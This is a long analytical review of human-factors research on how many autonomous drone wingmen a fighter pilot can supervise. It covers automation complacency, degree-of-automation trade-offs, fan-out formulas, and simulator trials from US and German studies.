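Automation complacency, which means checking a system less than one should because it seems to work, is a greater concern in a fight. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it in a simple computer flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting the system's failures. But when monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

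The effect therefore seems to have depended on participants having other things to do. They could monitor the automation well when that was their only task, but once they also had to fly and manage fuel, those whose automation behaved consistently probably checked it less often. This may have been a reasonable use of limited attention. A busy pilot would probably do the same with a wingman that works the same way every day, and would then be slow to notice when it stops working.

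In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or miss a problem that the aid did not flag. This bias affected teams as well as individuals.

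Even people who notice a failure may respond to it slowly. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, probably because people process information passively when they only watch decisions being made.

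People in this experiment had no other task, so competing work did not cause their slow takeover when the automation failed. They also did not report less workload at higher levels of automation while it was working.

Supervisors may perform better if they keep part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in an experiment closer to air combat. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made the largest tracking errors under manual control, and they responded faster when monitoring under partial automation than under full automation. This supports leaving weapon release to the pilot for the sake of performance, apart from any legal or ethical requirements. But for a pilot with several wingmen,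 weapons decisions tend to come at the busiest moments.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Most of these experiments were small, and they used different tasks, so a 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 of them to test whether the same pattern held across studies. Some of its researchers later summarised and defended it in a reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when software takes more responsibility for a given stage of a task or covers later stages. The stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works but makes things worse when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

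Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, and counted two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau. If $C$ pairs of conditions have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have the opposite order, then without ties

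$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A value of 1 means the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls. The averages across studies were as follows.

| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after the person has to take over | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −.24 |

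The pattern matches the lumberjack effect, but the evidence that automation reduces workload is the weakest part of it. Of the 12 studies that asked people about workload, six found that it fell with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it rose. The average narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In one of the two studies where workload rose, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people performed better and had more situation awareness with more automation, but felt they were working harder. The averages show how consistent the effects were, not how large, because the method counts only whether a difference was significant.

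A separate analysis covered six studies in which automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. An autonomous wingman that receives a goal and chooses its own manoeuvres is automation of the second kind. The correlation with performance after takeover was −.90, but only two of the six studies measured that performance, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

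In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested whether the effect holds for professionals. Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

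Wickens and colleagues gave five reasons to doubt this conclusion. The software that guided the crews through their procedures never failed. The fault was a stuck valve in the plant, and better software would be expected to help people deal with that. The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important, so a crew member could do well on it without knowing whether a given valve was open or closed. The study had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. The crews' own ratings also indicated more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

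The criticism of the awareness measure is strong, but the criticism about the valve is weaker, because failures in real operations often involve more than the automated system. In their rejoinder to fifteen commentaries on a later paper, Skraaning and Jamieson endorse the view that operators regard any fault that takes away the automation's help, or makes it behave wrongly, as an automation failure. They list ways this happened in airline accidents, including bad sensor data and hidden modes of operation. They also cite a review of driving studies by Kanaan and Donmez, which classified 93 automation failures and found only two in the category that includes bad sensor data. Another commentator, Shayne Loft, admitted that experiments, including his own, usually present failures at random. Participants therefore can't learn when to expect trouble, as experienced operators do.

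Accident records are evidence that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron catalogued in 2019, 58 per cent involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. But the list leaves out flights on which crews caught the failure in time, so it can't show how often more automation leads to a worse recovery.

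Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work settings. But the sceptics' evidence doesn't help advocates of autonomous wingmen either. Jamieson and Skraaning's control-room crews did not recover worse with more automation, but the study didn't find the expected reduction in workload. If these crews are a better guide to fighter pilots than students are, there is less support for both the warning about automation and the promise that it will relieve pilots.

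Earlier studies of partly automated driving also disagree about workload. Some found that drivers supervising the car had an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Because of this disagreement, Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

### How much of this carries over to a fighter?

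Like fighter pilots, the participants in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues had to control something by hand while an automated system worked beside them. The experiment gives good reason to expect that pilots will miss some of their wingmen's failures, and each extra wingman adds something else to check. The nuclear study had professional operators, but they worked in teams of three on a procedure. A fighter pilot has similar expertise but far more competing demands, so neither experiment is a close match.

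Short missions reduce some of the risks that Bainbridge described. A pilot has flown to the fight, knows the plan and has a picture of the battle, while a control-room operator might be called in to deal with a fault. But the pilot may still know little about what a wingman has seen or why it turned, and may have only seconds to find out, whereas Bainbridge's operators could take a quarter of an hour to get a feel for their plant.

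Skills decay over months, so short missions do not prevent the loss. The planned autonomous wingmen don't fly the pilot's own jet, so pilots will keep their flying skills but could lose practice in the jobs they hand over, such as scouting or jamming. Air forces can counter this because they train constantly and can make simulated wingmen fail as often as they like. But Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should also teach general strategies for solving problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training and procedures. These often treat variation in how people work as a defect, although few would succeed if people did not adapt them to circumstances.

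Taking over from a wingman also differs from taking over from an autopilot, because the pilot will not normally fly the wingman by hand and only has to give it a new order or do without it. Bainbridge advised designers to shut a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as an example where it is not. An autonomous wingman is an exception, because it can circle somewhere safe or fly home while the pilot carries on. That option should make many failures much less work than the research on takeover suggests. However, the pilot can't just send away a wingman that is jamming the radar of a missile site within range of the crewed jet.

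A pilot will probably find it harder to notice a wingman's failure than an autopilot's, because a distant wingman is only a symbol on a screen. The wingman's software may also hide damage by compensating for it, as the controller did with the clogged valve. Skraaning and Jamieson cite Air Transat Flight 236, an airliner, as a real case of an automatic system hiding a component failure. Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously is difficult to follow in combat. Transmitting a detailed report of every fault may reveal the wingman's position, but if it stays silent, the pilot may not know whether it is following the plan, unable to transmit, or shot down.

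Machine learning makes this problem worse. In 2023 the engineer Mica Endsley, who worked on the 1995 experiment, extended Bainbridge's list to artificial intelligence. She argued that people struggle to understand such systems and judge their limits, even though the systems still aren't intelligent enough for many of their intended uses. Skraaning and Jamieson mention a machine-vision system that dismissed sensor data because it did not match the system's predictions. A wingman could dismiss a radar contact in the same way and report that the sky was clear, with no sign of a fault.

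It is also uncertain whether busy pilots will hand over work. Bainbridge cited a report by Sinaiko that people let a computer do most of the task assignment when their workload was light, but overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy. Penney describes flight leads doing the opposite with human wingmen they trust, giving looser instructions when short of attention. If pilots treat autonomous wingmen the way Sinaiko's operators treated the computer, they will delegate to them while cruising but often override them in combat.

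## How many autonomous wingmen can one pilot supervise?

The US Air Force's planners assumed two autonomous wingmen for each advanced fighter. How many a pilot can supervise depends partly on how often each wingman needs attention and for how long. Robotics researchers use these two measures to estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise at once. They developed the method for ground robots, and others have since applied it to drones.

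Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on one vehicle to get it working well again. Neglect time is how long the operator can then leave it alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain neglect time with a simple robot that drives in a chosen direction until it meets an obstacle. The same robot needs attention sooner when there are more trees and rocks in the way. A wingman would likewise have a much longer neglect time on a quiet patrol than near enemy missiles.

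Each vehicle goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and needs the operator for IT of it. An operator with no other work can therefore supervise

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

vehicles. A car needs almost constant steering, so its neglect time is close to zero and nobody can drive two at once.

As an example with invented times, suppose a pilot can leave a wingman alone for 75 seconds and must then spend 15 seconds on it. During those 75 seconds the pilot can attend to five other wingmen, so the estimate is six. The reciprocal of this estimate, here one-sixth, is the share of the pilot's time that one wingman takes. If we measure attention by time alone, this share is the $c$ in the earlier formula for a pilot's workload.

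### Switching and waiting

Six is too high if the 15 seconds cover only deciding on an order and giving it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the vehicles to see which needs help, getting reacquainted with its situation, deciding what it should do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command takes a minor part of that time when there are several robots. Voice control may therefore save pilots less time than its advocates hope, because it mainly speeds up giving orders.

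If the pilot needs another 10 seconds to reorient to each wingman's situation, interaction time rises to 25 seconds and the estimate falls to four wingmen. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, also count this reorientation as part of interaction time. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded mouse movements and clicks but not when a person understood the new problem.

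They also added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each wingman in the example waited 25 seconds on average, the estimate would fall from four to 2.5. A waiting vehicle doesn't take up the operator's time, but it performs badly for longer, so fewer vehicles are working well at any moment. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

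To measure the waiting, the researchers asked 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, to supervise four simulated drones sent to destroy targets. The drones started with planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. The software that helped them keep to the schedule came in four versions. The simplest showed a table of times, and another showed the same information as a timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

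Most of the waiting happened because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. These lapses accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time when there were few changes of plan and 72 per cent when there were many. Waiting time here includes the time that drones waited while the operator was working on them. In the harder sessions, accounting for waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent even with the most automated software, and by up to 67 per cent with other versions.

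The version that warned of busy periods did not help as intended. People fixated on improving the schedule, which made them slower to notice drones that needed immediate attention. This is a concern for cockpit aids that propose solutions to the pilot, although only three people used each version. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real strike, which probably made it harder to keep up.

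### More wingmen or a less busy pilot?

The participants in that experiment had little to do except supervise drones, whereas a fighter pilot also has to fly and fight. If these jobs take half of the pilot's time, the estimate falls from four wingmen to two. If better autonomy raised neglect time from 75 to 175 seconds, the estimate would be eight for someone who only supervises and four for the pilot.

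| Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out with all of the operator's time | Fan-out with half of it | Time that two wingmen take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 s | 15 s | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| 75 s | 25 s | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 175 s | 25 s | 8 | 4 | 25% |

With the better software, a pilot supervising two wingmen spends 25 per cent of the time on them instead of 50. If the number of wingmen doubles to four, the pilot is as busy as before. The improvement can reduce the pilot's workload, allow a larger formation, or do some of both.

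*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) described a trend in robotics research towards having operators use the time that autonomy frees up to manage more robots. An air force that buys autonomous wingmen to expand its fleet has a good reason to do the same. If commanders keep adding drones until pilots can only just cope, better software will not reduce pilots' workload. Advocates who promise both a lighter workload and more aircraft for each pilot need to say how they will divide the freed time between the two.

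The estimate of two wingmen also leaves the pilot no spare time, since flying and fighting take half of it and the wingmen take the rest. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If that limit applied here, the pilot would have 20 per cent of the time left for wingmen, enough for less than one with the original software and about one and a half with the better software. The limit is only a rough guide for fighter pilots, but a pilot in combat needs some spare time for surprises, so a fan-out that fills every second is too high.

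### Neglect time depends on the pilot too

A wingman that can work alone for 175 seconds saves the pilot time only if the pilot leaves it alone for that long. Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time in advance by placing a simulated robot at a random point, giving it a goal and timing how long it kept making progress. People actually left the robots alone for much less time than this. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and many gave it nearer goals because they didn't trust it to solve small problems.

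In the example, a pilot who still intervenes every 75 seconds gets no benefit from the better software. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because neglect time combines what the robot can do with how the person divides their attention. He measured the two separately, and in three experiments his model predicted fan-out more accurately than the older ones. He concluded that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well their attention matches the robots' abilities, not on autonomy alone. His conclusion is close to the argument for calibrated trust.

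However, autonomy does make a large difference. Olsen and Wood had university students race to find targets in a maze with up to 18 simulated robots, and measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. The students kept about 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around them. With fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1.

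When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because each robot ran into trouble sooner. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from slow ground robots to jets. At 250 metres a second, a wingman covers almost 19 kilometres in 75 seconds, and an order given at the start may no longer make sense by then.

### Supervising drones from the ground

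The number of drones one person can supervise from a desk varies widely between experiments. In *Multi-UAS HITL*, a NASA study by Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), 15 pilots controlled one, three or five simulated drones similar to the MQ-9 Reaper in 40-minute sessions. They had to circle over assigned areas for a set time, watch a sensor and avoid other air traffic. They had no automation designed to help with several drones.

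| | One drone | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Missions per drone | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Average time a drone circled for too long | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |
| Workload (sum of NASA-TLX ratings) | 32 | 66 | 76 |

Five drones got more done in total than three, but each drone did less, and many kept circling after they had finished because the pilot hadn't given them the next job. This is the kind of waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell added to the formula. Reported workload doubled between one drone and three, and one pilot said, "Five is definitely the workload max".

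The pilots kept the drones safely apart from other traffic in almost every case. Their response times depended less on the number of drones than on whether conflicts with other aircraft happened at the same time. When only one drone had a conflict, and the pilot was looking at it, the pilot responded in about 12 seconds whether there were one, three or five drones. When two drones had conflicts at once, pilots took about 17 seconds to respond for the drone they were looking at and 28 to 30 seconds for the other.

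Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, reported on supervision of many more aircraft. Oregon State University and Wing, a drone delivery company, tested six people who supervise drone deliveries. They watched 25 to 30 simulated drones in one hour-long session and 80 to 100 in another. In both sessions, crewed aircraft came near the drones and the weather turned bad. The researchers estimated workload from wearable sensors that recorded signals such as heart rate, eye movements and speech. Overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the sessions.

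Adams and colleagues wrote that these results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That conclusion is too strong for a study of six people, who all had the larger number of drones in their second session, when they had more practice. But the study does show that the number of drones can matter very little when each one hardly ever needs a person. Wing's drones fly their deliveries and respond to unexpected events without help. The supervisor mostly watches the airspace and the weather, and can pause the whole operation. Each drone needs almost no interaction time, so the fan-out formula would also give a very high number.

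Autonomous wingmen are unlikely to be like this in a fight. An enemy is trying to deceive and destroy them, and the pilot wants them to do different things as the battle changes. Pausing all of them could leave the crewed jet without the jamming or scouting it depends on. The supervisor at a desk also has two large monitors, isn't subject to G-forces and isn't in danger. NASA's task was closer to a wingman's because each drone needed new assignments, but its pilots weren't flying their own aircraft either. These ground results are therefore better evidence of what a dedicated battle manager could handle than of what a fighter pilot could.

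### Keeping track of drones in a cockpit

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested how well pilots know where their drones are. Five professional military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flight hours, sat in a simulator of a single-seat attack helicopter at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. They didn't fly it, but used a touchscreen map to assign tasks to drones. Written instructions told them which drone to use and what task to give it, such as sending the drone called White to attack a target. They started with one drone, and the researchers gradually added more until there were seven.

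Between tasks, the pilot sometimes received an instruction to look at a certain drone. Cameras tracked the pilot's eyes, and the researchers timed how long the gaze took to move from the instruction to the drone. They reasoned that a pilot who knew where the drone was would look straight at it, while one who didn't would have to search.

The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots seemed less aware of where their drones were once they had more than two. They had expected the limit to be between five and seven. They also thought performance became more variable with more drones.

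The data only weakly support a limit of two drones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had only 6 to 16 measurements for each number of drones. The pilots were slower with three drones than with seven. Responses varied almost as much with two drones as with six or seven, which the researchers attributed to too little training beforehand. The pilots worked with larger numbers of drones later in the session, so practice may have hidden some of the difficulty of tracking more drones.

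The recordings of where pilots looked are more informative. When pilots knew a drone's position, they looked almost directly at it. When they were less sure, a common error was to look first at the wrong drone, usually one they had dealt with recently, and then immediately at the right one. Pilots who were even less sure searched the map. In one case, the pilot's gaze stopped near two targets and a navigation point before reaching White, all within half a second.

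Half a second is small compared with the 10 seconds of reorientation in the worked example. But a hurried pilot who mixes up two drones could send the wrong one into a missile's range, which could be far worse than the delay of looking again. The test also covered only position. A pilot who knows where a wingman is may not know what it is doing, how much fuel it has or whether its jammer works. The pilots in Munich had no aircraft to fly, so the same task would probably be harder in a real cockpit, though the researchers thought a realistic mission might make positions easier to remember.

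### What the count leaves out

Fan-out is calculated from average times, but events in combat bunch together. Suppose a pilot has two wingmen that each need an average of 25 seconds of attention in every 100, which takes up half of the pilot's time. An enemy radar then detects the whole formation. The pilot spends 30 seconds defending the crewed jet and 25 seconds giving new orders to one wingman, so the other waits 55 seconds. NASA's pilots were much slower to respond when two drones had problems at the same time, and they didn't have to defend an aircraft of their own.

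The basic formula also assumes that the vehicles work independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, state this assumption and a second one, that the operator is remote from the robots. Neither is true of a fighter formation. When a jammer failed in Roza's mock cockpit, for example, the pilot had to interact with both the faulty drone and its replacement. If wingmen protect one another or attack together, an order to one may require new orders to the others, so the work can grow faster than the number of aircraft.

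Dependence can also reduce the work if the wingmen coordinate among themselves. A pilot could send a pair to scout a site with one order, and the pair could count as one vehicle in the formula. Perkins found that operators had to control large teams of robots in groups, but that this made individual robots harder to observe and direct. The pilot would therefore save time while the pair worked well, but might take longer to identify which aircraft had gone wrong.

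Finally, fan-out does not measure whether the pilot makes good decisions. Crandall and Cummings point out that a shorter interaction isn't always a better one. They propose also measuring how well a robot performs while the operator is helping it and while it is alone, and how well the operator chooses which robot to help next. For example, a pilot might approve whatever a wingman suggests in three seconds, without checking its situation. With a neglect time of 75 seconds, the formula gives a limit of 26 wingmen for this pilot, who would approve every mistaken suggestion the software made.

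## What happened to workload when pilots commanded drones in simulators?

Most participants in the fan-out experiments had no aircraft of their own to fly. Researchers in the United States and Germany have had pilots command drones from simulated fighter cockpits, which is closer to the job of a pilot with autonomous wingmen. Their results seem to conflict. A model based on the American trials predicts that three drones raise a pilot's average workload by a quarter and overload the pilot at the busiest moments. In the German trials, no pilot reported feeling overwhelmed.

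### Three drones against four enemy aircraft

The American trials were part of a US Air Force study called Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM). *Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine experienced former military pilots took part. After some practice, each pilot flew four engagements in a virtual cockpit, flying a fighter and commanding three drones against four enemy aircraft. They had ten minutes to destroy the enemy aircraft before a friendly bomber arrived and became open to attack. An engagement ended early if the pilot died, all three drones were lost or all four enemy aircraft were destroyed.

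The pilots could give detailed orders, such as to turn left or change height, or broader ones, such as to attack a target. Software coordinated the drones and carried out the orders.

Andrews and colleagues estimated workload with a task model built from video of the trials, not from pilots' ratings. They listed the pilots' tasks, from scanning the sky to checking on a drone, and scored each one. Receiving a radio call scored 6.6, giving a drone an order about 7, watching the drone carry it out about 11, and attacking an enemy with the pilot's own jet about 13.

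The video also showed how long each task took and how often it succeeded. Using these times and success rates, the researchers simulated the engagement many times, with four strings of tasks running side by side: flying the jet, directing the drones, fighting with the jet and listening to the radio. If $A(t)$ is the set of tasks under way at time $t$ and $s_i$ is the score of task $i$, the workload at that moment and the average over an engagement of length $T$ are

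$$W(t) = \sum_{i \in A(t)} s_i, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T W(t)\,dt.$$

In the model, for example, steering towards a target (about 11) while watching a drone (about 11) gives a pilot a workload of about 22, and a radio call raises it to about 29. Following earlier studies, the researchers treated 60 as saturation, the level at which a pilot has about as much work as a person can do effectively. They then removed the drones and ran the model again.

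| | Pilot with three drones | Pilot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 42.34 | 33.83 |
| Highest workload in an example run | 61 | 47 |
| Enemies that survived, out of four | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Runs in which all four enemies were destroyed | 18.4% | 0% |

These scores are not on the NASA-TLX scale, so it is a coincidence that 42 is close to the average of 43 that F/A-18 pilots reported after simulated combat.

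The drones raised average workload by 8.5 points, or 25 per cent, and the peak by 14 points. Both averages are well below 60, but at the busiest moment the pilot flying alone had 13 points to spare and the pilot with drones had none. The peaks come from one example run of each version, so they are a better guide to the pattern than to the size of the difference.

### Why radio calls caused the peaks

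In the example run with drones, workload passed 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in. A call adds about the same amount of work with or without drones, but supervising the drones had already raised the pilot's workload. On the way to the fight, the lone pilot's workload was mostly between 32 and 34, while that of the pilot with drones was 40 to 42. When the attack began, the pilot with drones was scanning the sky, checking whether a target had been destroyed and steering the jet. Without the 6.6 points added by the call, the peak of 61 would have been about 54.

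Pilots can often choose when to check a drone or give it an order, but they can't choose when a radio call comes in. The model therefore has a separate sequence of tasks for the radio, and a call can come during an attack as easily as during a quiet period.

A real pilot who was this busy would probably ignore the call or answer it late. Andrews and colleagues conclude that communication may suffer during air combat. A missed or late call could be dangerous even if the pilot feels in control, because it might be a warning. They also expect real missions to have more radio traffic than their model included, and recommend that the pilot handle less of it.

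### A lone pilot is a weak baseline

A lone pilot destroyed about 0.2 of the four enemies on average, and a pilot with three drones destroyed about 2.4. This compares one aircraft with four, and almost any three extra armed aircraft would have helped. A better comparison would be with a flight lead and three human wingmen facing the same enemies, which would show whether drones fight as well as human wingmen and whether they take up more of the lead's attention.

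The workload comparison has a similar weakness. To model the lone pilot, the researchers removed the work of commanding drones and left the pilot's other tasks the same. The drones therefore had little chance to relieve the pilot of anything, and workload was unsurprisingly higher with them. This corresponds to the case in the earlier workload formula where the pilot still flies by hand and each wingman adds its share $c$.

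No pilot in the study flew alone against four enemies. The model's lone pilot has a fairly calm ten minutes, with a workload that falls as low as 18, while nearly all the enemies survive. A real pilot in that position might spend most of the fight avoiding missiles, and countering an enemy's attack has one of the highest workload scores in the model. Drones that drew some of the enemies away could then reduce the pilot's workload. We can't tell from the model how often this would happen.

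Other simplifications probably make the model's workload too low. Andrews and colleagues left out some of the scanning that pilots do to keep track of the situation, the physical strain of hard turns and any unexpected events. They also assumed that all pilots were equally skilled and that pilots sent their drones ahead before joining the fight. They checked the model's results and timings against the ATACM trials, but that check doesn't show that its workload scores match what the pilots experienced.

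Andrews and colleagues still thought that the better mission results were probably worth the extra work. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), a master's thesis based on the same model, concluded that a pilot could command up to three drones against four enemies with an acceptable workload by mixing detailed and broad orders. That conclusion is reasonable for the average workload but harder to accept for the peaks, unless someone or something reduces the radio traffic.

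### Ordering a result in the Munich simulator

The German trials took place at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, which also ran the helicopter simulator test of how well pilots keep track of drones. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) describes a trial with eight German Air Force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. Seven had between 1,000 and 3,500 flight hours, and one had 480. They sat in a fast-jet simulator with a stick, a throttle and a large touchscreen.

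The cockpit used task-based delegation. Suppose the pilot wants a drone to destroy a missile launcher:

1. The pilot touches the launcher on the map, and a ring of actions opens around it. To keep the list short, the ring offers only actions that fit the target and the type of mission.
2. The pilot chooses an attack. The software has already filled in some of the details, based on interviews with German fighter pilots, and the pilot can change them.
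3. The pilot adds the task to the mission plan, a timeline with a row for each aircraft. A drone without the right equipment shows no free slot for the task.
4. The drone's own software plans the route, flies there and carries out the attack.

In the third step, the pilot decides how much to leave to the planning software. The pilot can let the software choose the aircraft, or can name a drone, put the task at a particular place in that drone's queue, or fix the start time as well.

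The planning software also keeps the plan consistent when the pilot changes it. Suppose one drone must photograph the launcher before a second drone attacks it, and the pilot gives the first drone another site to scout on the way. The software works out the extra flying time and delays both the photograph and the attack to match. Without the software, the pilot has to notice that the attack now comes too early and reschedule it by hand.

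Pilots can also give an order to the whole team, such as a complicated attack that needs several aircraft. The software divides the order into tasks and assigns them, and the pilot can move a task to another aircraft.

The researchers put the planning in one program on board the crewed jet partly because of earlier experiments at the institute. In one design, where the drones negotiated tasks among themselves, pilots became complacent and had less situation awareness and control. In another, the drones' cooperation produced complex behaviour that the pilot found hard to follow.

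### How much time the planning software saved

In the first experiment, each participant flew four missions with three combat drones. They had the planning software in two missions and arranged the timeline by hand in the other two. They had to scout, attack and inspect important targets, and deal with air-defence missiles that appeared without warning.

The software saved an average of 0.9 seconds per order (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62 seconds), or about a minute every 67 orders. The researchers left out orders that took more than 20 seconds, most of which came from manual planning. The delays were concentrated in orders that affected other tasks, like the photograph and the attack in the example. The software made these orders significantly faster, so its value lies mainly in complicated cases, some of which the average excludes.

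Orders to the whole team saved more time. They were 9.5 seconds faster on average than giving each drone its tasks separately, and participants used them in 81 per cent of the situations that needed several aircraft. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because participants chose which method to use and may have planned by hand when a situation was unusual. The saving also shrinks when the pilot has to correct the plan. Participants moved nine of the 105 tasks that the software assigned to drones or the crewed jet this way. All nine were tasks it had given to the pilot's own jet and the pilot didn't want.

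Participants also made planning mistakes, such as breaking a constraint. They took about 20 seconds on average to find and correct a mistake with the planning software, compared with about 180 seconds by hand. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 45 kilometres in three minutes, so a mistake that lasts that long could spoil an attack. The result is plausible because the software pointed out conflicts directly. But participants made only five mistakes, three by hand and two with the software, so one very slow correction could account for much of the difference.

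Giving orders faster reduces the time pilots spend interacting with drones, but that saving is relative to another way of commanding drones. It doesn't show how the pilot's workload compares with flying without drones.

Participants most often chose a particular place in a drone's queue, although individual habits differed. This choice of closer control is weak evidence of a light workload. Heilemann and colleagues took it as a sign that participants were not overtaxed, because an overloaded pilot would probably have let the software decide. But Sinaiko's operators, whom Bainbridge described, overrode the computer more when they were busy.

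### Full missions and what they left out

In a second experiment, each participant flew six missions from take-off to landing, at three levels of difficulty. The crewed jet led different mixes of combat drones and swarms. Participants started with a suggested plan and had to adapt it as the situation changed.

All the pilots could operate the team efficiently, and none ever felt overwhelmed. They trusted the drones and spent little time monitoring them. Commanding a swarm took about as much effort as commanding without one, because the pilot gave orders to the swarm as a single unit. The swarm would count as one vehicle in the fan-out formula.

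These are encouraging results from experienced aircrew in missions that they mostly rated as realistic. However, the cockpit removed much of their normal work. The radar was largely automatic, and software managed other systems and helped to fly the jet. The participants used the autopilot more than 70 per cent of the time. Heilemann and colleagues expected future fighters to be similar and cited the F-35 as an early example. They assumed that flying would take so little effort that guiding drones from the cockpit would usually be about as complex as guiding them from a ground control station. If so, the experiment is better evidence about a battle manager in a highly automated jet than about someone who is also flying and operating the sensors.

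The researchers also did not make the drones or the planning software fail, though they recommended that future studies do so. Without failures, we can't tell whether the participants' trust was well calibrated, or whether they would have missed failures as busy people did in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment.

Heilemann and colleagues also acknowledged that delegation may take too long in time-critical situations. On the way to the fight, a pilot can easily touch a target, choose an action and place it on a timeline. But when a missile site within range switches on its radar, the pilot may need a drone to turn away within a few seconds. The researchers thought software might have to help plan in such cases.

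### Later tests with fighter pilots

Dudek (2025) continued this work in a doctoral thesis at the same university, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*. In one study, ten German fighter pilots led three drones against ballistic missile launchers and then supported troops on the ground. After the mission, the researchers replayed it with each pilot and asked why the pilot had or had not used each command.

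The pilots used commands correctly in 178 of the 241 cases they discussed. In 39 cases, the command did not suit what the pilot wanted, most often because the pilot had accepted the software's default scouting height, which was above the clouds, where the drone's cameras couldn't see the target. In 22 cases, the pilot did not use a command that would have helped, often because the pilot didn't think of it.

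Pilots also spent more effort positioning the drones than one might expect from task-based delegation. They repositioned drones in 56 of the 178 correct cases, nearly a third. Sometimes they moved a drone away from danger or closer to its next job, and sometimes they made up for the drone's poor behaviour. A task model in which the pilot gives an order and then leaves the drone alone would not include this work.

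A second study, with eight fighter pilots, focused on how pilots give orders. The pilots had to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a river by sending three drones to attack them. They gave orders by touch, by voice, or by looking at a target and pressing buttons on the stick and throttle. In some missions they could choose the method.

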